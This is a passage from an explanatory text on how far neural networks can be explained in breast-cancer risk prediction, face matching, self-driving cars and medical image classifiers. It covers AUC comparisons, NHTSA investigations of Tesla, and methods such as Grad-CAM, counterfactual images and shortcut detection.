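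The table compares Mirai and AsymMirai on screening mammograms from Emory University. The last column shows the share of Mirai's advantage over guessing that AsymMirai keeps. For one year, this is (0.79 − 0.5)/(0.84 − 0.5).

| Cancer within | Mirai's AUC | AsymMirai's AUC | Share of the advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 | 85% |
| 2 years | 0.74 | 0.69 | 79% |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 | 82% |
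| 4 years | 0.72 | 0.67 | 77% |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 | 76% |

This one comparison therefore recovers roughly four fifths of Mirai's predictive ability. Donnelly and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly, but Mirai was significantly better over every prediction period. The one-year figures are less informative than the others because some of those cancers were probably already present when the mammograms were taken.

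The two models can disagree about individual women even though their AUCs are similar. The correlation between their scores was about 0.7, so they share only about half of their variation (0.7² = 0.49). In one case, AsymMirai gave a woman with two breast implants a moderate risk because one of the images left out an implant, while Mirai correctly placed her in the lowest fifth for risk. The team says it cannot explain Mirai's decision when the two models differ, except that it depends on more than asymmetry.

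Even where AsymMirai and Mirai agree, the explanation is incomplete. AsymMirai's box shows where the breasts differ most, but the difference is calculated from unlabeled features from Mirai's first network. It could reflect density, texture, the pattern of ducts or something without a name. Nobody has an independent measure of the asymmetry that Mirai responds to, whereas software can measure the length of a retinal vessel without the network that uses it.

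The partial explanation is still useful because it shows testers where to look for errors. A badly positioned breast creates a false difference between left and right. AsymMirai gave a healthy 73-year-old woman a high score, apparently for this reason, and Mirai put her in the 84th percentile. Testers could not have identified positioning as the likely cause from Mirai's score alone.

When AsymMirai's box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next, its three-year AUC was 0.92, much higher than the study's other results. But this figure is based on only five cancers among 549 women. Most of the other women in the group had breasts that had barely changed and were at low risk.

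### What a patient gets from Clairity Breast

An AUC of 0.71 is useful for sorting large groups but weak for judging a single patient's risk. At the rate in the Emory collection, 26 of 1,000 women would later develop cancer. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier calculations, the 100 women with the highest scores would include only about eight of them. Mirai and AsymMirai both did worse for Black women than for White women (Mirai's three-year AUCs were 0.69 and 0.77). Black patients supplied under 4% of Mirai's training data.

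Clairity Breast is the first product of this kind to reach American clinics using the image alone. It comes from a Boston company that the radiologist Connie Lehman founded in 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it on 30 May 2025 under the name Allix5. The FDA's order (2025) describes its output as the percentage probability that a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. The product accepts images from only two families of machines, both made by Hologic.

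The company has only briefly described in public how its software predicts risk. According to the news release in Applied Radiology, *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), the software identifies "subtle patterns that may not be visible to the human eye". Nobody could test that statement by changing an image, because no feature is specified. The company puts more emphasis on accuracy, and told Diagnostic Imaging that it had validated the software on more than 77,000 mammograms.

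The FDA's order similarly requires the maker of any such product to test it on data independent of the training data, to report results by hospital, demographic group and type of machine, and to keep monitoring performance after the sale. The maker must describe the algorithm and its inputs and outputs, but doesn't have to list the features the model relies on. The order also sets no minimum AUC, so the maker chooses a goal and must justify it clinically.

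The maker must show that the model is well calibrated, as well as that it ranks women by risk. A model is well calibrated if, among women who receive a score of 3%, about 3 in 100 develop cancer. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration. If a fault tripled every score, the ranking would stay the same, but a woman whose risk was 2% would be told it was 6%, and might have years of extra scans. The maker must also show that the score stays stable when the patient's position changes. AsymMirai exposed a weakness in Mirai on this point. It is not publicly known whether Clairity's model compares the two breasts in the same way.

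Radiologists see the risk score only after they finish reading the mammogram, so that it doesn't sway them. The percentage can then go to the patient, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has given its first such score, and women there can request one with a routine screening, AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports. A woman who asks why her risk is 6% will get no reason that refers to her own breasts. Her doctor can compare the score with her age, family history and genes, but if these conflict with the score, neither of them can tell whether the model has detected something new or reacted to a poor image. The FDA also warns that a woman may take a low score to mean no risk and skip her regular screening.

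### From a face to a distance

A face-matching program doesn't give a score to one image. It compares two. The program first finds the face in each photograph and rotates and scales it so that the eyes fall in standard places. A network then turns it into a feature vector, typically a few hundred numbers long. For two photographs with vectors a and b, the program calculates the distance

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

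and reports a match if d is below a threshold. Many products use a similarity score instead, which rises as the distance falls.

A face-matching network is trained on photographs labelled only with identities. Training moves the vectors of the same person's photographs closer together and pushes those of different people apart. Features such as noses and jaws aren't labelled, so the network can use any pattern that stays the same across one person's photographs and differs between people.

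The maker can state all of this, but cannot point to the feature behind a given match. One could list how much each entry added to the distance, but the entries have no names, and there is a mathematical reason not to expect each one to correspond to a nameable feature. For example, if the vectors had only two entries, with photograph A at (0.6, 0.8) and photograph B at (0.8, 0.6), their distance would be about 0.28. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees moves A to (−0.8, 0.6) and B to (−0.6, 0.8), but leaves the distance unchanged. The same is true with 500 entries and any rotation, so a score based on distance does not favor having a single entry track the width of the nose. Some direction in the space may well track that width, but somebody would have to find it and then show that it mattered for the match in question.

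### Error rates, and what they leave out

The best public measurements of face-matching accuracy come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests programs that companies submit. In one-to-one tests, a program decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports the March 2026 results for more than 350 programs. Even the program ranked 112th on border photographs missed only 1.08% of true matches, at a threshold where it would wrongly match one pair of strangers in a million.

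A police search is harder, because the program compares one face with a whole database. With 12 million people in the database, a false-match rate of one in a million would produce about 12 wrong matches per search. The threshold for a match has to be much stricter, so the program misses more of the right people.

NIST (2021) distinguishes two ways to run a face search. In "identification", the program returns only the candidates, if any, whose similarity exceeds a threshold. In "investigation", the threshold is zero, so the program always returns the closest faces, even if the person is not in the database. A human examiner then has to decide whether any of them match.

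For identification, a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database and gave a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches for people who were not, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). For investigation, in results from August 2025, a program from the American company ROC failed to put the right person first in "just below 0.001 percent" of searches among 1.6 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests*. That figure is probably a fraction misprinted as a percentage, which would make it 0.1%. In August 2026, the French company Idemia announced that it led most of NIST's search tests, including the largest, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

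The chance that a particular match is right depends on both these rates and how often the person searched for is in the database. Suppose police run 10,000 searches with NEC's error rates. If 100 of the people are in the database, the program correctly matches nearly all of them and wrongly matches about ten of the others, so one match in eleven is wrong. If only ten are in the database, about half of the matches are wrong. ROC's figure can't be used for this calculation because it covers only searches for people who were in the database.

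Accuracy also depends on the quality of the photographs. With good portraits, the best programs NIST tested in 2018 had error rates below 0.2% among 12 million people. But for at least 10% of the images, ageing or poor image quality made true matches indistinguishable from false ones, and a person had to judge. Programs have improved since then, but a frame from a shop's security camera can be far worse than any photograph taken at a border desk.

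### Face matches as evidence

A human examiner who confirms a match can cite features, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, but these may have nothing to do with why the program selected that face. They are also weaker evidence than they seem. A search through 12 million faces selects whoever looks most like the suspect, so even the wrong person will usually bear a close resemblance. An examiner will then find many similarities, and so may an eyewitness who sees the candidate's photograph in a line-up.

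Defendants have therefore asked for information about the search itself, and American courts have ruled both ways. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court ruled against a man convicted of selling cocaine who wanted the other photographs the search had returned. The court held that he had not shown they would have changed the outcome. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a man accused of robbery information about the program that had led police to him, including how it worked and how often it made mistakes.

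The New Jersey approach fits the technology better. A defence expert can use the list of candidates and their scores to check whether another man came almost as close, the original photograph to check whether police edited it before the search, and NIST's tests to check how the program performs on images of similar quality. There is no list of the facial features the program relied on, and handing over the source code would not produce one, because the program's strategy is in its weights.

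### Driving without written rules

Unlike a face matcher, which gives one answer about two pictures, a driving system has to act many times a second, and each action changes what its cameras record next. In older systems, neural networks found the cars, lanes and traffic lights, and a program then applied rules that engineers had written, such as stopping at the line if the light is red. After an error, an engineer could often find the rule that caused it.

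In end-to-end driving, a trained network handles most of the steps from sensor input to a planned path. Engineers often train it by imitation, adjusting the network until its planned path resembles the one a human driver took in a recording. According to Tesla's release notes from early 2024, version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips. Wayve, a British company, has pursued this approach since it started in 2017, so it had few hand-written rules to replace.

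Networks trained to imitate human drivers can also learn shortcuts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that can see the brake light on the dashboard. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the human is braking, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. It then predicts the driver's braking in the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the car has braked.

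Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras with radar, laser sensors and detailed maps. Large neural networks also do much of the processing in its system. Waymo says the system produces an explicit description of objects, lanes and signals before it plans a path, and that a separate check examines each planned path before the car follows it. An engineer can then at least investigate whether an error was in the description of the scene or in the plan. The design doesn't explain how either was produced, since networks carry out both steps.

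### What engineers can reconstruct after an error

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has published the fullest public list of what a driving system's records might contain. In October 2025 it opened an investigation after reports that Teslas running Full Self Driving (FSD) had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

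In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline was to include what the system perceived, such as the state of each traffic light and whether that reading was accurate. It was also to include the path the system planned, what it showed and told the driver, and how the driver steered and braked. NHTSA also asked for the causes and "failure mechanisms".

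Records like these can settle some questions. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator. The log records the pedal's position as a single number, so investigators can read it without interpreting a network. NHTSA is also investigating the crash, according to Campbell (2026), *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

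It is harder to say why a network planned a path. Suppose the log shows that the system recognised a red light and planned to cross anyway. In a system with written rules, that would point to a faulty rule. An end-to-end network may use the recognised light only in a side output that feeds the driver's screen, and base the planned path on something else, such as the car ahead starting to move. Some of the cars in NHTSA's files apparently stopped at a red light and then drove through it, which is hard to explain as a failure to detect the light.

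Engineers who have the recordings can test such ideas by painting out the car ahead, running the video through the software again, and seeing whether the planned path changes. This works best for the first moment of an error. If the altered plan has the car braking earlier, the recording no longer shows what the cameras would have seen, and the engineers need a simulator to generate the later footage.

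Makers can also fix an error without explaining it. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the fault was probably repeatable, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with it. Tesla could confirm a repair by driving through the intersection again, but that would not show whether the fault remains at other intersections that share whatever caused it. Knowing the network's strategy would help Tesla find out.

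### Investigations of Tesla in late 2026

NHTSA's other main investigation of FSD concerns glare, fog and dust. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone, and added software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software either failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver too late. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

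In March 2026 the agency upgraded this case to an engineering analysis, which covers 3.2 million cars and is required before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for videos, drawings of the planned path, a description of any poor visibility that the system cannot recognise, and everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The red-light case has moved more slowly. NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to submit its last answers because there was so much data to review (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

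NHTSA defines the suspected defect in the visibility case by the system's behaviour, as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. It can establish such a failure without knowing how the network reaches its outputs. An earlier case about Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, also concerned behaviour. NHTSA closed that case after Tesla had recalled every car with Autopilot because the system did too little to prevent misuse.

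Some information about Tesla's crashes is missing for reasons unrelated to neural networks. NHTSA believes that gaps in how Tesla stored and labelled its data may have led the company to report too few crashes. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late crash reports, which Tesla blamed on a fault in its data collection. Tesla also has details of its reports withheld from the public. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash on Route 55 in New Jersey. Tesla's data shows that driver assistance was on, but the rest is redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem in November. Driver assistance can be engaged without being at fault, as the Texas crash shows, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was at fault when the details are redacted.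 In a letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) also called the statistics behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

The newest cases concern driverless cars. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification on the day the service began (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition included three videos but cited no crashes.

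### Helping a driver to predict the car

With FSD in an ordinary Tesla, the driver remains legally responsible and must be ready to take over. That is difficult if the car does something the driver had no reason to expect. NHTSA is looking into whether sudden moves, such as a lane change into oncoming traffic, leave drivers too little time to react. Drivers need some idea of what the car is about to do, though they don't need to know the network's full strategy.

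Daws (2026) reports in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* that Motional, an American developer of driverless cars, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have built a system that explains a car's decisions as it makes them. Researchers from both organizations had already published a method of this kind in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). They linked the workings of a learned planner to concepts that people understand, ran the planner in a real car, and found that the explanations helped the human driver predict what the car would do.

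Better predictions are useful, and the method has the right goal, but they don't prove that the planner uses the stated concept. If the screen shows that the car is slowing for a parked van, engineers can check by switching that concept off inside the network and leaving the rest alone. The planned path should then no longer include slowing down. If it still does, the driver has a useful forecast with the wrong reason attached, and the forecast may fail on a road where the stated reason and the real one don't occur together.

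## Heat maps and edited images as tests of what a model uses

Researchers usually start with a heat map to find out what a vision model relies on. In earlier examples, heat maps marked the optic disc in photographs of the retina and the corners of chest X-rays. How much a heat map proves depends partly on the method used to calculate it.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (2016), by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, introduced one of the most widely used methods. The method suits networks whose layers preserve information about position. The last such layer produces a stack of small grids, each showing where in the image one learned feature is present and how strongly. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50 produces 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 cells.

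To explain a score s, such as the score for pneumonia, the computer works out how steeply s would rise if the number in each cell rose slightly. It averages these slopes over all N cells of a grid, which gives the grid a single weight:

αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ ∂s/∂Aₖ(p)

Here Aₖ(p) is the number in cell p of grid k. The computer then multiplies each of the m grids by its weight, adds them up cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

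H(p) = max(0, α₁A₁(p) + α₂A₂(p) + … + αₘAₘ(p))

Finally, it stretches the result to the size of the photograph and colours it in.

Suppose a pneumonia network had only two grids, one for haze with a weight of 0.5 and one for lettering with a weight of −0.2. A cell with a haze value of 4 and a lettering value of 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it lights up. A cell with values of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to zero, so the map leaves it blank even though the lettering there lowers the score for pneumonia. A real map merges 2,048 unnamed features into one colour, and each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, too coarse to separate a small vessel from the tissue beside it.

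### Heat maps from scrambled networks

A heat map can look convincing even if it depends little on the network. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), compared the maps of a trained network with those of the same network after scrambling its weights. A scrambled network can no longer do its task, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes how researchers can scramble the weights one layer at a time. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of networks trained on correct and on shuffled labels.

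Grad-CAM passed, but two related methods that give sharper pictures, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), both are essentially edge detectors. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and its maps look much the same after the weights have changed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such a map by the Grad-CAM map, so it has the same problem. A doctor who saw a tumour crisply outlined in one of these maps might think the network had found it, although a network with scrambled weights would have given a similar outline.

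*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original test's result depends on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and produced a clearly different map for a network with random weights. A method that fails the original test can therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark regions that had little effect on the answer.

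### Maps that specialists find convincing

Asking specialists whether a map looks right does not solve the problem. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (2026), Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues trained a network to diagnose diseases from cross-sectional scans of the retina. They asked 21 ophthalmologists to rate, from 0 to 4, how well the regions marked by three kinds of heat map fitted the network's diagnosis. Only 24% of the ratings for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, were 3 or 4.

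The team's own method, TRAST, was the favourite, with 61%. It marks the parts of a scan whose features differ most from those of the whole scan, and it does not use the diagnosis to calculate this. Replacing the weights of the network's final classifier with random ones would make the diagnoses useless but leave the TRAST maps unchanged. Maliagkani and colleagues therefore present the ratings as a measure of clinical plausibility, not of how the network works.

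Heat maps can also change even when a model's performance stays the same. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration tested two heat-map methods on a network that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms. When they changed the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the network's accuracy stayed stable, but the maps changed noticeably.

### Similar accuracy, different maps

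Models that predict about equally well can produce very different heat maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used six existing networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. They froze each network and trained a small predictor on top of it ten times, with different random seeds and different splits of the pictures. The predictions from the two best networks had average correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the human ratings.

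The Grad-CAM maps for a picture agreed well among the ten versions of one network, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Some agreement was to be expected, because all ten shared the same frozen network. Agreement between different networks was generally weak. When the researchers instead covered small patches of each picture and recorded how the prediction changed, the maps of different networks had almost nothing in common.

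Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in strategy. Two of the six models, both VGG models, were predicting a picture's technical quality. This worked fairly well because quality and authenticity ratings were highly correlated (0.84), but once the researchers removed the effect of quality, the VGG predictions were almost unrelated to authenticity.

Different mapping methods can also produce different maps for the same predictions. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 models, then used two methods that work by covering parts of the picture to map what influenced the averaged predictions. The two sets of maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

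As in the retina studies, even an accurate heat map does not show which feature of the marked region matters to the model. A mole's darkness, border and number of colours all occupy the same pixels. If the model uses a slight pink tint across the whole photograph, there is no particular region to mark. Schirris and colleagues regard a heat map as a measurement that still needs explaining, much as nineteenth-century microscopists could see mitochondria without knowing that they supply a cell with energy.

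### Changing the image

Researchers can find out what matters within a region by altering the image and checking whether the model's answer changes. A counterfactual image is a realistic edit of the original, made to change the answer and so show what it depends on. If a model calls a mole malignant, the counterfactual might be a picture of nearly the same mole that the model calls benign. Such an edit tests whether the model uses a feature, while a probe tests only whether the model encodes it.

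Researchers edit the image with an image generator, a network that has learned what real images of that type look like, and allow only changes that keep the picture realistic. Adjusting the pixels without this limit until the model's answer changes rarely helps, because the result is usually an adversarial example, with changes too faint for people to see.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Google, describe a method of this kind called StylEx in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They first train an ordinary classifier and check that it performs well, since there is little point in explaining a model that has learned nothing.

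They then train a generator to reproduce the classifier's training images, while a second network is trained to distinguish the copies from the originals. The generator must also preserve the classifier's response, so if a photograph scores 0.9, its copy should score about 0.9 too. Without this requirement, the generator might leave out a faint detail that the classifier depends on.

The finished generator has many internal settings, each of which changes some aspect of the picture. For many images, a program moves each setting up and down by a fixed amount and records how the classifier's score changes. It keeps the settings that most often change the score by more than 0.15, and drops any that raise the score in some images and lower it in others.

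The settings have no names, so people have to work out what each one does. The team showed a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists examples with each setting turned up and down. The doctors described each visible change, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier.

### Eyeliner, blood vessels and bones

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight tasks using photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. The table gives each classifier's AUC and some of the image changes that raised its score.

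| Task | AUC | Changes that raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract (outer eye) | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens, a dimmer red reflection |
| High blood sugar (outer eye) | 0.70 | Paler edges of the eyelids |
| Low haemoglobin (outer eye) | 0.79 | Fainter surface vessels, thicker eyeliner |
| Male sex (retina) | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the choroid |
| Smoking (retina) | 0.71 | Wider veins |
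| High blood pressure (retina) | 0.78 | Narrower arteries |
| Any abnormality (chest) | 0.97 | Larger left side of the heart, different exposure |
| Black race (chest) | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones, lower collarbones |

Doctors already knew many of these signs, such as the spokes of a cataract and the narrow arteries of high blood pressure, which is a useful check on the method. The eyeliner, however, is a likely shortcut, because low haemoglobin is common in women of childbearing age and thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's score for female sex.

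The sex classifier was trained on UK Biobank photographs in much the same way as Google's original. Yamashita's team had already suggested that the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, are more visible in men. Lang and colleagues nevertheless call the result the opposite of what earlier research had indicated, and suspect that short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in the UK Biobank sample. Even when people can name a feature a model uses, they may not know why it helps.

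For race, the panel noted that conspicuous bones can indicate higher bone density but declined to call the difference biological, since nutrition and environment also affect bone. Gichoya's networks still recognised race with most of the bone hidden, so a network may use visible bone without needing it. The position of the collarbones depends partly on how staff take the X-ray, which fits the evidence that networks detect the view. But the effect was the opposite of what the panel expected, and the researchers could not fully explain it.

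StylEx comes closer than a heat map to testing what a classifier uses, because it changes one setting and measures the effect on the score. Its weak point is naming what each setting changes. A setting that the panel calls "eyeliner" might also darken the lashes, and the classifier might be responding to the lashes. For some settings, the experts could see a change but could not describe it. The direction of a change can also be hard to name. The study links abnormality to overexposed X-rays in one place and to underexposed ones in another.

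Four of the eight classifiers had AUCs below 0.8, the rough minimum the team had set, and the AUCs for smoking and blood sugar were well below it. The study also does not measure how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from the named features.

### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

StylEx works best on standardised images and can perform poorly on ordinary photographs of skin, where lighting, distance and background vary. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used a different generator to audit five classifiers that detect skin cancer.

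| Classifier | Status at the time | Some of its distinctive cues |
|---|---|---|
| Scanoma | Free smartphone app | Pinker image suggests melanoma; skin grooves suggest a benign mole |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Free smartphone app | White spots and visible pores |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Research model; a later version had approval for public use in Europe | Skin grooves suggest a benign mole |
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a famous research model | Pinker image suggests a benign mole |
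| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of a 2020 competition winner | Darker surrounding skin and a blue-white veil suggest melanoma |

The auditors extracted the networks from the apps' installation files without needing the makers' help, then checked that their versions gave nearly the same scores as the originals. The audit leaves out some other well-known models because their creators refused to share the weights.

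All five classifiers had to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. None did so satisfactorily on 282 photographs that were not public when the auditors obtained the models. The photographs included many people with dark skin and some rare conditions, which made the test hard.

The generators made a more benign and a more malignant version of each of 192 images for every classifier, 960 pairs in all. About half of the images were ordinary photographs, and the rest came from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The auditors kept an image only if, for every classifier, the two versions fell on opposite sides of the cutoff and looked free of artefacts to both participating dermatologists.

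The dermatologists then examined the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which classifier or which version they were looking at. They decided which picture looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The auditors grouped these descriptions into a list of standard terms for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. This makes the result less likely to merely reflect what the auditors expected to find.

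For every classifier, the most common difference between the paired images was how dark the mole was, and the dermatologists noted this in most pairs. A darker mole nearly always made the classifier lean more towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm, which rated darker moles as more benign in dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. The classifiers also responded to other signs that doctors use, such as several colours in one mole or an irregular network of pigment.

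Many of the other cues had little to do with the mole. Brown spots on the surrounding skin made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely. Hair usually shifted predictions towards benign in dermatoscope images, but could shift them towards melanoma in ordinary photographs. A model may be using hair or skin grooves as a proxy for the mole's location on the body or the patient's age.

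In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently shifted the classifiers' answers towards melanoma. The effect was strongest in the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which had been trained only on images of light skin. The edited pictures cannot show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting. Either could lead to more false alarms for people with dark skin, because many cameras are designed for light skin and reproduce dark skin less accurately.

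Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which picture in a pair looked more malignant, but some of the other systems were more accurate. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

### Changes the classifier may not use

The main objection to counterfactual images is that the generator may change features the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the generator darkens a mole and removes the hair around it, and the classifier's score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A dermatologist would record both differences, but only one may have affected the score. If darkening the mole alone gives 0.8 and removing the hair alone leaves the score at 0.2, the hair made no difference. But a generator often can't make the two changes separately.

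DeGrave and colleagues tried to prevent such extra changes. In the original version of their method, the network that checks for realism compared each "malignant" picture with real images that the classifier had scored as malignant. If those images contained more rulers, training could push the generator to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them. They changed the network to compare each picture with all real images, which removes that pressure. They also compared the benign and malignant versions with each other rather than with the original photograph, so that any flaw the generator adds to both cancels out.

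The auditors could test the conclusion about colour without a generator. They used a formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and ran them through the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the edited pictures had suggested. This is good evidence that both models use colour balance, which depends on the camera and the light. The auditors had no similarly reliable way to change most of the other cues, such as pigment patterns, so the evidence for those is weaker.

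The objection still applies to newer generators, even though they make more realistic pictures. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. They added noise to a photograph of a retina and had the model remove it. At each step, a classifier nudged the picture towards "healthy" or "diseased", while a penalty kept it close to the original.

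Ten specialists then tried to pick out the artificial photograph from sets of three. They succeeded 36% of the time with these pictures, where guessing would give 33%, and more than 80% of the time with pictures from an older method. In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease and correctly judged 81% of real photographs and 78% of artificial ones, so the added or removed damage was medically recognisable.

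Neither test shows that the classifier used what had changed. A generator trained on many images of diabetic retinas may add several kinds of damage that usually occur together, even if the classifier responds to only one, and greater realism could make this harder to notice. An ordinary classifier often gave the generator too little guidance to produce visible damage, so the team combined it with a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, which was less accurate (90.0% compared with 92.4%). The pictures therefore partly reflect what the second classifier uses.

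### Grouping shortcuts across a dataset

Another approach looks for patterns in heat maps across a whole dataset, without using an image generator. A single average map can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues compare the audited model's heat map for each image with those of two other models. One learns the same task from balanced data, and the other learns to predict the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex. They suspect a shortcut where the audited model's map resembles the shortcut model's map more than the balanced model's map can explain. They then group images with similar patterns.

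To test the method, they planted shortcuts in five collections of images. In one, 90% of the chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs came from women and 90% of the others came from men. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on these images differed by 41 percentage points between the best and worst groups of patients, compared with 12 points for the model trained on balanced data. The method traced the shortcut to the area around the breasts and the lower parts of the image outside the lungs. In all five collections, it also helped find images the model was likely to get wrong.

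Covering the regions linked to the real task reduced accuracy more than covering random regions in nearly every case, so the models evidently used them. The evidence for the shortcut regions is more mixed, because covering them narrowed the gap between groups for chest X-rays but widened it in some other collections. The auditor must also know in advance which attribute might be a shortcut, and even then the method shows only where in the image the cue lies.

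### Trying to refute an explanation

Researchers can test an explanation, however they arrived at it, by using it to predict answers the model has not yet given. Schirris and colleagues define an explanation as a description in words that makes such predictions. A good one must be possible to refute, and changing its details should spoil its predictions. It also shouldn't depend on the reputation of whoever proposed it.

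Researchers tested a published model that estimates colorectal cancer patients' risk from microscope slides. They had inferred from earlier analyses that aggressive tumour tissue and tumour cells that invade fat raise the score, while healthy-looking tissue and well-organised immune cells lower it. To test this, they moved a small window across a slide so that it gradually took in one of these features, and watched how the score changed.

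The score rose as tumour cells mingling with fat came into view, as predicted. But it also often rose when healthy glands came into view, which contradicts the explanation. Immune cells lowered the score in many places and raised it in others. Moving the window is an imperfect test because some tissue drops out on the other side, but the pictures are real, so no generator can have added anything to them.

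For a larger test, the team had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that accepts text and images, describe 132 small patches of tissue. GPT-4o then used each description and a given explanation to predict whether the risk model's score would be high or low.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | AUC, all 132 patches | AUC, 29 patches with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
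| Immune cells raise the score, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise the score, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

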